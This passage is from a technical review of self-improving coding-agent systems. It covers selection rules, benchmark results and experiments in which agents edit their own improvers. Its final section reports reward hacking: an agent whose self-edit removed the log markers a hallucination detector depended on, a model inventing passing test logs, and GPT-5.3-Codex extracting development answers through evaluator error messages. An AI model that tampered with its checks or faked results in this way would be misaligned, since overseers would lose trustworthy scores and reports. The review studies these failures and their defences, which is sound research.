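- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof treats the Gödel machine as holding one parent and one child. The machine keeps one of them, modifies it, and chooses again. It can never return to an agent it has rejected, so all later agents belong to the clade of the one it keeps. The value of keeping an agent is the expected performance of the final agent that results, which in this setting is the kept agent's CMP. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP at every step is therefore optimal.

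The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions remove most of the practical difficulty. Wang and colleagues point out that Schmidhuber's original machine has a single life, with no repeatable trials, and that its search for proofs takes up real time. The machine in the theorem is also given the true quality of every agent, so it needs no tests, which use more resources than anything else in a real search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has to replace the true CMP with an average of past results, and the theorem puts no limit on the error this causes. The theorem also doesn't explain why an archive helps, because the machine it describes has none.

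### How much the new rule gained

The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same initial agent and a budget of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 edited the agents' code and the smaller GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two open Qwen models filled these roles. The table reports processor time as the hours that CPUs were allocated to each run.

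| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | run failed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On each benchmark, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks. Scores on 60 tasks are too noisy for a gap that small to show that the new rule finds better agents. SICA's SWE-bench score also comes from an incomplete search, because after 360 tests its prompts repeatedly exceeded the model's context window and it could make no further progress.

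Processor time falls much more, by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and almost 7 on Polyglot. Some of this reduction comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from how well CMP predicts good descendants, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues then ran a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests. The success rate with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. They also tested whether the gain carried over to SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. There they compared the final agent with SWE-agent, a human-designed system that led the official leaderboard in September 2025. Because 93 of the Lite tasks also appear in SWE-bench Verified, they reported separate results for the other 207.

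| Agent and model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

With the same model, the evolved agent solved one more unseen task than SWE-agent. This is effectively a tie, and it supports the claim of "human-level" design in this limited sense. The agents in the last two rows differ in model as well as scaffold, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the scaffolds. The rise from 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen tasks, about 11 extra solutions, is more useful because it shows that the search found changes of some general value.

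### How selection can raise scores without good edits

A good selection rule can accomplish a lot even if the edits are poor. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 tasks that both parent and child attempted. According to Rong He, edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. With test noise accounted for, the edits' real effects still varied by about 6.4 points.

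Variation of this size is enough for selection to raise scores. If edits have no effect on average but their effects have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the best of five edits will gain about 7 points. Four such steps would account for a rise from 20% to 50% if each child inherits its parent's gains and the tests identify the best child.

Real tests are noisier than that, so He simulated the whole search, with the actual rules for picking parents and keeping children. On average, the simulated edits had a true effect of zero. The best agent typically reached 51%, and in nine out of ten simulations it scored between 37% and 65%. The real search reached 50%. The simulation also nearly matched the result of the run without an archive, which barely improved.

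He took the size of the variation from the same logs, so this is not an independent prediction, and it doesn't rule out other explanations. But it shows that the archive and the tests could have produced the whole rise by keeping and reusing lucky edits. If this explanation is right, progress should speed up when the edits get better, and two systems from 2026 try to improve them in different ways.

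### Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing lineages

CMP ignores anything in one lineage's records that might help another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of selecting agents but use the archive's records to inform the edits. In the earlier systems, each edit usually starts from the log of one agent failing one task. Their system adds two alternatives:

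- It can show the editor the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, to reveal a weakness that recurs.
- It can show the editor two agents from different lineages attempting the same task. If one succeeded, the editor looks for what it did differently and adapts the idea to the other agent's code. It does not copy the code itself.

Both use logs already in the archive, so they require no extra tests. The program favours test tasks that some earlier agent has failed, so that such comparisons are possible more often.

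The reasoning resembles ordinary debugging. Suppose a task depends on eight parts of the scaffold, one of which is broken. After a single failure, an editor choosing at random has a one-in-eight chance of picking the broken part. If the agent fails another task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only two parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they assume the comparison is sound. Comparing two failures with different causes could just as easily mislead the editor.

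In the experiments, both methods ran 200 tests and made 24 new agents, using the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the SWE-bench subset, the initial agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel version reached 78.3%, a lead of only three tasks. The lead was much larger on the Polyglot subset, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel version raised it to 93.2%. On tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the initial agent scored 16.7%, the agent from the Mendel search on Polyglot scored 26.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 13.3%.

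These results suggest that an archive can be more useful as a source of evidence than as a ranking of possible parents, but it is less clear which part of the evidence helps. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparison between lineages, the Polyglot score dropped to 74.6%, slightly below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. When they removed the comparison between tasks instead, it was 79.7%, barely above it. The two comparisons added 15 points together but almost nothing separately. They may complement each other, but a lucky run could produce the same pattern, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how often they could repeat them.

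### ELITE: successors without benchmark runs

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that runs the search without an archive or a benchmark. ELITE reads the current agent's source code and proposes seven improvements. The agent implements each one separately, producing seven children. The model then reads the changes, decides which are compatible, and writes a single successor that combines the best ideas.

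Automatic checks confirm that the successor's code compiles, its tools load and a simple trial conversation runs properly. If the successor fails these checks, ELITE keeps the parent and tries again. Nothing in this process measures how many tasks an agent can solve.

Ren and colleagues compared the three methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older methods used the results on these tasks to guide their searches, but ELITE did not. The researchers then tested the final agents on two other benchmarks that no method had used. All scores are averages over three complete searches.

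| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Test runs in search | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

ELITE almost matched the others on the tasks they used for selection and beat them on the other benchmarks. Its search took 4.9 hours, compared with 15.7 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 43.2 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although the methods had different budgets and ran different numbers of processes in parallel. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% against the others' 50.0% and 48.3%, but again scored highest on the other two benchmarks.

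One control run casts doubt on the idea that the older methods had merely adapted to the benchmark. In it, ELITE made only one child per round and adopted it if it passed the checks. This version received no benchmark results, so it could not have adapted to the benchmark through selection. Yet its score rose to 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro and stayed at exactly 64.0% on both other benchmarks. Some scaffold changes may help more with SWE-bench Pro than with the other tasks.

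The same control run used a procedure much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's run without an archive, in which each working child replaced its parent, but it gained more than 20 points, probably because its edits were better. In the first successful round of one full ELITE search, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from their parent's 60%. When most edits help this much, a search needs little selection to make progress. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, edits did about as much harm as good, and the archive was far more important.

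Testing still helped somewhat. In another control, the program tested all seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. This version scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest of any version, but did worse than the full ELITE on the other benchmarks. These two controls were each run only once, so small differences between them mean little.

The basic checks mattered much more. Without them, the average score on SWE-bench Pro over three searches was 59.4%, slightly below the initial agent's, and the scores on the other benchmarks fell by more than 12 points. So ELITE can work without a benchmark, but it still needs some tests. One of the seven children in that first successful round scored only 3.3%, which shows how badly a single edit can go wrong.

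The early gains also came from an agent with obvious defects, including an editor that could only replace whole files. In the search that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first successor raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the four later ones added only 5 points in total. ELITE also improved a better scaffold, raising the SWE-bench Pro score of mini-SWE agent with Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7% to 83.3%.

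As the easy improvements run out, it becomes harder to tell from the code alone whether a change will help. Two of the later successors in the DeepSeek search scored lower than the agents they replaced. ELITE had no scores showing the decline and no archive to restore the better version from. Ren and colleagues suggest adding an archive, but they would still need a way to choose which of its agents to return to without test scores.

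## Letting the agent rewrite its own improvement procedure

The Mendel Gödel Machine and ELITE make better edits because people wrote better procedures for proposing them. The agents in these systems cannot change those procedures, however capable they become. *Hyperagents*, a paper from March 2026, revised in November, describes a system without this restriction. DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) keeps the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine but lets each agent rewrite the procedure that produces its children.

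### The regress argument

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnoses each agent follows a prompt that no agent can edit. The prompt has slots for a GitHub issue, a code patch and private tests, which make little sense for an agent that judges research papers.

Rewriting the prompt for each new job would help, but it would not restore the link between doing the job well and editing code well. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems. This does not teach it to modify its own program, so a rising poetry score is no reason to expect better self-edits.

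A program added to improve the improver would itself be fixed, so it would need another program to improve it, and so on without end. *Hyperagents* concludes that a system can escape this regress only if it is self-referential, meaning that the part that makes modifications can also modify itself. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, had pursued the same idea with neural networks that modify themselves. They removed the separate top-level optimiser but kept a rule that gives more computing resources to better-performing solutions.

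That leftover rule illustrates the standard reply that every real system keeps some fixed part. *Hyperagents* acknowledges this, listing hardware, execution environment and objective as examples, and claims only to have made much more of the system modifiable. This weakens the regress argument considerably, because if any fixed part were enough to cap a system's progress, self-reference would not help either. The limit must therefore depend on what the fixed part prevents. A fixed Python interpreter prevents very little, because Python can express any computable program, while a fixed prompt about GitHub issues prevents a lot once the task is no longer coding.

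A system can also avoid an endless stack of improvers without self-editing. *Dalek* (2026) describes Metaⁿ, which keeps a single improvement operation fixed, applies it recursively to changing inputs and stops when the results converge. The regress argument is therefore a reason to try an editable improver, but only experiments can show whether it does better than a good fixed one.

### Two agents in one program

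A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves tasks, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The researchers made the first version of each as simple as they could. The task agent puts the task into a prompt, calls the foundation model once and returns the answer. The meta agent has a terminal and a file editor, and its entire instruction is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. The meta agent's code also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but neither is included in the instruction.

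In each round, the search picks a parent from the archive with the rule based on scores and children. The parent's meta agent then edits a copy of the whole program. If the resulting child works, it joins the archive with whatever meta agent it now contains, and that meta agent will make the edits if the child later becomes a parent. The difference from the older system comes down to one missing step:

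```
Darwin Gödel Machine:
    plan  = diagnose(parent)                 # people wrote this step
    child = parent.modify(parent, plan)

DGM-H:
    child = parent.modify(parent, archive)   # the parent decides what to change
```

The meta agent may change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling and how the program reads the model's answers. It may also change the order of steps and how often the program calls the model, within a time limit for each round. It may not change the foundation model, the tasks, the evaluator, the total number of rounds or, except in one experiment, the rule for picking parents. The researchers kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming and to make runs comparable.

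The evaluator scores only the task agent, so a better meta agent spreads through the archive only if its descendants score well enough to become parents. The formula for Gödel Agent also doesn't score the improvement procedure directly, and DGM-H doesn't fix this.

### Coding, paper review and robots

The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median with a 95% interval. With only five runs, such an interval extends from the worst run to the best.

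On Polyglot, DGM-H ran with the same models and for the same 80 rounds as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300–0.380) on the search tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280) on the full benchmark. The older system had reached 0.380 and 0.307, respectively. The editable improver brought no visible advantage in coding, although DGM-H did about as well without a diagnosis prompt designed for coding.

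The other two tasks are further from programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula a learning algorithm uses to score how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. During the search, the goal was to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function to make it raise its torso as high as possible. Each run covered both tasks together for 100 rounds and used about 84 million tokens.

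| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-H with the initial meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
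| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement in judgement. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and the researchers say this does not mean the model had no ability to review papers. Once the format is right, even a useless reviewer scores about half, as shown by one evolved agent that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 20 points than to 70. The median run scored 8 points above the existing AI reviewer.

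The gain on the robot task was smaller. Rewarding height directly, as the existing solution does, produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, for a score of 0.348. A jumping robot gets higher, but it has to crouch first, which a simple reward for height discourages. The DGM-H agents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, whereas agents from the hand-customised system often wrote rewards that led only to standing. Some of the gain again came from fixing a basic error. The initial agent's code often failed to run because it referred to variables that did not exist, and an agent in the eighth generation fixed this by adding a list of the valid variables to its prompt.

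The most important comparison is with the hand-customised system. The researchers rewrote its fixed diagnosis prompt to cover the new tasks, and this change alone raised its scores on two tasks from failing to respectable. DGM-H had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because with five runs each, the researchers' paired test can reach significance only if every pair favours the same method. The result does show that DGM-H did not need the human customisation.

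DGM-H did significantly better than the version that used the initial meta agent throughout, and the researchers conclude that improvements to the meta agent contributed to the gains. But this control is very weak, because its meta agent had only a one-line instruction that mentions neither the test results nor the program's purpose. In the median run, 100 rounds of edits did not produce a working paper reviewer. A person could have made the control stronger by adding a sentence telling the meta agent to read the results. The comparison shows that DGM-H can recover from a poor improver, but not that an editable improver beats a good fixed one. The hand-customised comparison was inconclusive on that point.

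### Moving the improver to a new task

To measure the improver itself, the researchers introduced a metric called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new task agents, without changing itself. The metric is the gain from the best of them:

imp@k(M, A) = score(best of the k new agents) − score(A).

Validation scores determine which agent is best, and a separate test set measures the gain. Because M stays fixed, the metric does not count any improvements an agent makes to its improver. It measures only how well M already improves task agents, which the scores in the archive do not measure directly.

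The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five DGM-H runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each agent assigns every solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

They did not simply take the hyperagents with the highest scores. They chose each one by how much its descendants had improved on it:

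G(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d,

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations from i to j. A child that scores 10 points more than the agent contributes 6 points to this average, and a grandchild that scores 20 points more contributes 7.2. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible. Like the clade measure in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, G judges an agent by its lineage, but it gives more weight to early gains.

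With k set to 50, the transferred hyperagents had a median gain of 0.630. The researchers then reset either the task agent or the meta agent in each hyperagent to its initial state by removing all the edits made to that part.

| What they transferred | Median imp@50 (95% interval) | The five runs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |
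| Only the meta agent | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Only the task agent | 0.100 (0.000–0.560) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Neither part | 0.000 (0.000–0.130) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. All five transferred meta agents worked well on a task that was not used to develop them, while the transferred task agents helped substantially in only one run. In the same test, agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine, using that system's own procedure, had a median gain of 0.0 (0.0–0.010).

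This is better evidence that self-editing can make an agent better at improving agents than the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments provided. In those experiments, the better editors also worked on better agents, so it was hard to separate the editor's skill from the quality of the agent it edited. This comparison uses the same starting task agent whether or not the meta agent has evolved, and the difference is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

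The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The graders also started from zero because of the answer format. One evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks, so a program that repaired the format and gave every solution full marks would gain about 0.35. The comparison is again with the one-line instruction, and the researchers report no test of a meta agent with a sensible instruction written by a person for this task. Because imp@50 counts new agents rather than computation, some of an evolved meta agent's advantage may also come from calling the model more often in each round.

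The test also doesn't measure how long such gains continue. In a longer run of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents had no significant lead.

### The tools that the agents built

The evolved meta agents differ from the initial one mostly in what they do before making an edit. An early change added a function that collects recent test results, counts successes and failures, and puts a summary into the meta agent's prompt. The initial instruction did not include this information.

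Another agent wrote a performance tracker, which saves each generation's score with its task and the time. It calculates a trend by averaging the last five scores and subtracting the average of the five before them. A positive trend means recent agents scored higher. The tracker returns no trend if there are fewer than ten scores.

The agents also built a persistent memory, a file in which the meta agent stores its conclusions for later generations to read. In one entry, it compares several paper reviewers. Generation 55 was 63% accurate but accepted only a quarter of the papers. Generation 64 was 61% accurate but more balanced. Generation 66 accepted 94% and was only 52% accurate, which the meta agent attributes to an over-correction in the previous generation. In the next entry, it plans a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers.

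Other additions include a check that warns when nearly all predictions are the same. The prompt also includes advice that depends on how many rounds remain: fundamental changes if more than five are left, and bug fixes and cautious adjustments if two or fewer are left. One agent also recorded that telling the model to be "rigorous and critical" had not worked reliably, so a later version had the model list a paper's weaknesses first and then apply set rules for rejection.

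As the researchers stress, nobody asked for any of these tools, but trackers and memory files are ordinary software, and the model that wrote them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, must have seen many examples in training. Later agents' use of the tools is more notable. The researchers attribute the successful transfer to these tools, but they did not repeat the test without the tracker or the memory, so it is unclear how much either one contributed. Reading the test results before editing might account for much of the gain.

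*MetaShare* (2026), which presents a competing method, criticises how this memory works. A record of a failed change stays within one lineage, in whatever form the agent wrote it, so an agent on another branch can repeat the mistake. The archive stores only agents and their scores, which do not show which changes helped or did harm.

### An outside test

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on six games, most of them text-based. After the search, it scored higher on new instances of five of the games. In a combat game, its score rose from 0.597 to 1.433. Across the six games, the final agents had kept 345 separate changes, none of them to the improver, although the system was free to edit it.

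The researchers then applied the same method to a different scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, and explicitly allowed it to develop its improver. This time, between 20.5% and 45.2% of the changes that the agents kept concerned the improver, depending on the model. A control with a fixed improver shows how much these changes helped in the combat game:

| Agent | Score on new instances |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, before any changes | 0.751 |
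| After a search with a fixed improver | 1.207 |
| After a search with an editable improver | 1.326 |

The search with a fixed improver achieved about four fifths of the gain. The original DGM-H, which had not changed its improver, scored higher than either.

These results come from games, and the last comparison from only one of them, so they do not contradict the transfer test. But they suggest that the value of an editable improver depends on how good the improver is to begin with. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, the benchmark sends the improver feedback after each task. The one-line meta agent in the original experiments got no such feedback, so it had more room to improve by rewriting itself.

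### Letting agents pick the parents

In a further experiment, *Hyperagents* also let the agents edit the rule for picking parents. The rule was initially random selection, and the agents could replace it with any other.

In every run, they arrived within a few rounds at versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard alternative to Thompson sampling. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

bonus = c × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) ),

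where n is the number of children the agent has, N is the total number of children and c sets the weight of exploration. An agent without children gets about three times the bonus of an agent with nine. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some raised c by 40% when the scores in the archive became too similar. The model had probably met the basic formula in its training data, so the agents may have recalled it rather than worked it out.

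The researchers compared three versions of the search, again with five runs each, and averaged the test scores for paper review and robot reward design. The initial agent's average was 0.030.

| Rule for picking parents | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Written by the agents | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Written by people | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is significant, and the worst run with the hand-written rule scored lower than the worst run with random selection. The medians are in the expected order, but five runs are too few to show whether the agents' rules helped.

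The researchers suspect that the agents' selection rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. Another possible explanation is that the search had no way to keep the better rules. The newest agent in the archive always picked the next parents, whatever its own score. Nothing measured how well its rule worked, and a good rule could lose its influence as soon as a child from another branch joined the archive.

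Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, describe a system that does test its rules. EvoX searches for solutions to individual problems, such as packing circles into a space or scheduling database transactions, and does not modify agents. It also starts with random selection, but it uses each search strategy for a window of W attempts and then scores the strategy by the progress made:

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W.

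Here s_start and s_end are the best solution scores at the beginning and end of the window. The logarithm gives more weight to progress from a high starting score, where further gains are usually harder. If progress falls below a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy, using the record of which earlier strategies worked and in what circumstances. The solutions found so far remain available.

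With 100 attempts per problem, EvoX outperformed open systems with fixed strategies on 96% of the mathematics and systems problems. On 172 competitive programming problems, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the others. These results suggest that an editable search rule can improve performance when the system measures what each rule achieves. But the formula for J, the threshold and the evaluator all stay fixed, so EvoX can identify a better strategy only by a measure of progress that people chose.

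## What the test score rewards and what it misses

Apart from ELITE, the language-model systems described so far all depend on a score that people designed. This works as long as a higher score means a better agent. But scoring code has gaps like any other program, and an edit can use one to raise the score without making the agent better at its job. Researchers call this evaluation gaming or reward hacking. It does more damage in a self-modifying archive than in a single test, because the search then copies whatever scored well.

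### How selection magnifies a flaw

An agent's measured score has three parts:

score = real success rate + luck + unearned points.

An agent's score can overstate its ability because the agent got lucky or because its code exploits a flaw in the scoring. More testing averages out the luck, and the agent's children don't inherit it. But they do inherit code that exploits a flaw, and more testing only reproduces the inflated score.

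The parent-selection rule in *Hyperagents* shows how such code can spread. Suppose an archive contains ten agents that each solve 40% of the tasks. One edit then hits on a flaw worth 15 points, so the new agent scores 0.55 although it, too, solves only 40%. The midpoint m in the rule is the mean of the three highest scores:

m = (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.45.

At this midpoint, the score factor is 0.73 for the new agent and 0.38 for the others, so the new agent is about twice as likely to become a parent as another agent with the same number of children. If it has two children that inherit the trick, three agents score 0.55 and m rises to 0.55. The factors become 0.50 and 0.18, and the advantage grows to 2.7 times. An agent that has really improved, from 0.40 to 0.45, gets a factor of only 0.27, so the search is about half as likely to pick it as to pick an agent that uses the trick and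 has not improved.

The rule's preference for agents with few children does not prevent this, because each new agent that inherits the trick starts with none. Judging a parent by its lineage, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, may make the problem worse, because descendants that inherit the trick also pass more tests, which raises the estimate for the whole lineage.

Longer searches are more likely to find a flaw in the test. If each edit has a 1% chance of finding one, a search of 80 edits has a 55% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁸⁰), and a search of 500 edits has a 99% chance. A single edit that exploits a flaw can decide which agent is returned, because the search usually returns the one with the highest score.

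### The invented test logs

When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, sometimes stopped calling its tools and wrote out imaginary calls and results as ordinary text. In one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the model reported that six tests of some database code had all passed in a thousandth of a second, although it had not run any tests.

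The researchers set up a separate search of 150 rounds to stop this habit. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and only then could it earn a second point if the model used real tools in every call, so the highest possible average was 2. The agent's own code wrote markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitates such a log copies the markers too, so the detector looked for them in the model's own text.

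One variant, agent 96, scored 1.67, the equivalent of full marks on two tasks and half marks on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the agent could recognise invented tool calls, and then tried several ways of dealing with them. One was to delete any text describing a call that had never happened. This is a partial fix, since the model may still invent the call, but Zhang and colleagues count it as real progress.

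Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers, although the instructions prohibited changing them. The model still invented tool calls, but the detector found nothing because the model had no markers to copy.

The edit looked like routine cleanup, and a comment in the code described it that way. It replaced the markers with a tidier format for recording tool calls. It is unclear from the code whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, but intent makes no difference to the search, because an accidental trick earns the same score as a deliberate one.

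The basic mistake was to take the detector's evidence from code the agent could edit. In the main experiment, the benchmark's tests ran on the agent's finished solution, so changing the agent's logging could not disable them.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents. They report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see the code, though they give no counts. Agent 114 shows that hiding it was not enough. The instruction to leave the markers alone may even have suggested that the markers mattered.

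### How often agents game their tests

Estimates of how common gaming is depend heavily on what researchers count. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) uses a broad definition. Its agents repeatedly improved a piece of code, guided by a public set of tests, while the researchers kept a second, more realistic set private. A run counted as reward hacking if the public score rose and the private one did not. The study covers three frontier models and five agent configurations on two benchmarks: KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics chips, and ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-optimisation problems.

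By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were reward hacking. The share grew with the length of the run, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Such a rise is expected if each extra step gives the agent another chance to find a change that improves results only on the public tests.

The definition does not separate cheating from overfitting, so it counts a program that its author unintentionally tuned too closely to the public examples the same as one that tricks the scoring code. The agents also improved solutions rather than themselves. But a search that selects by the public score would favour both kinds of program, so the combined figure is still relevant to agents that keep an archive.

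*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar comparison to larger software projects. Its visible tests check each feature separately, and its hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. An agent that builds each feature just well enough to pass that feature's test will do badly on the hidden tests.

A narrower approach is to look for broken rules. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish two ways to break them: tampering with the evaluator and getting hold of the test data. Removing the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine was a form of tampering. Leaked test data plays a larger part in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, in which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents.

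Each coding agent in the experiment had 12 or 24 hours to write a program that solves tasks in one of five areas: mathematics, science, competitive programming, software repair and work in a terminal. During that time, the agent could submit its program to an evaluation service to see which development tasks the program solved. A different set of tasks determined the final score. The service kept all the answers in a separate container, limited the use of models and released the key to the final test only after development ended. Afterwards, an auditing agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 read the program and the logs.

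The auditor flagged five of the 117 runs, or about 4%. At least three of the five were by GPT-5.3-Codex. None of them gained anything in the final test. In one of the flagged runs, GPT-5.3-Codex's program scored 1.7% on the final mathematics test, compared with 25.0% and 38.3% in the model's other two attempts.

The most elaborate exploit occurred while Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex found that the evaluation service's error messages could leak information and used them to collect the answers to all 591 development questions in science. The final test had different questions, so the answers were useless there. But in an archive that picks parents by their development scores, an agent with those answers would have ranked at the top. A separate final test would have exposed it, but only after the search had used its compute on that agent's descendants.

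In a stress test, the researchers withheld the access that the finished program would need to call a model, which made the job almost impossible to do properly. Seven of eight runs broke the rules, and the other still produced a valid program. The auditor's verdict matched a human's in all eight. The agents had nearly always refused when the researchers simply told them to look for weaknesses in the evaluation, so refusing to cheat on request is poor evidence of how an agent will behave when honest work does not raise its score.

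The gap between 4% and 73.8% therefore mostly reflects the definitions and the defences that Lu and colleagues had built. The models they used, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest, so the rates may have changed.

Gaming did not lead to success. Only five of the 39 combinations of model and task area beat the average of programs designed by people, and four of those five used Claude models. In the better runs, agents waited longer between submissions to the evaluation service, but the number of submissions was only weakly related to the final score. Lu and colleagues conclude that successful agents put more work into the design and use the scorer sparingly, although this correlation cannot show that fewer submissions would help a weak agent.

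### Hidden and refreshed tests

An obvious remedy is to hide the scores used for selection. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides its tasks into three sets. The agent that writes the edits can see results from the first set. The system selects parents using results from the second set, which that agent never sees. The third set stays unused until the search is over. An agent therefore cannot tailor its code to the answers in the second set, and a trick that works only on the first set does not improve its chance of becoming a parent.

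But the search still selects agents by their hidden scores, so it will favour an edit that happens to exploit a flaw in the second set, even though no agent has seen that set. The third set will reveal the problem only if it doesn't share the flaw. Agent 114's trick would have worked on any SWE-bench task, hidden or not, because the same detector processed every log.

*EvilGenie* (2025) is consistent with this. It gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy and compared ways of detecting the cheating. Hidden tests added very little. A language model judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Reading the code can reveal tricks that no change to the test questions would expose, but a judge is also a scorer and has its own weaknesses.

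Asking the agent to criticise its own work is less reliable. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tried this at random moments or after a sudden jump in the public score. Self-criticism cut the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but did not consistently help on ALE-Bench. In some settings the rate went up.

Another remedy is to change the tests during the search. Iacob and colleagues tried this on the robot reward-design task from *Hyperagents*. At first the robot only had to walk. They then put an obstacle in its path and later made the obstacle wider. Finally, they asked the final agents to make the robot jump, which no agent had practised. The mean score was 0.365 with changing tests and 0.306 with fixed ones. The robot learned to jump in all five searches with changing tests, compared with three with fixed tests. Five searches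 are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that varied tests make narrow solutions less likely.

Refreshing the tests makes old and new scores hard to compare. An agent that solved 60% of last month's tasks may be better or worse than one that solves 50% of this month's. The search must either retest the old agents or risk choosing parents using scores from outdated tests.

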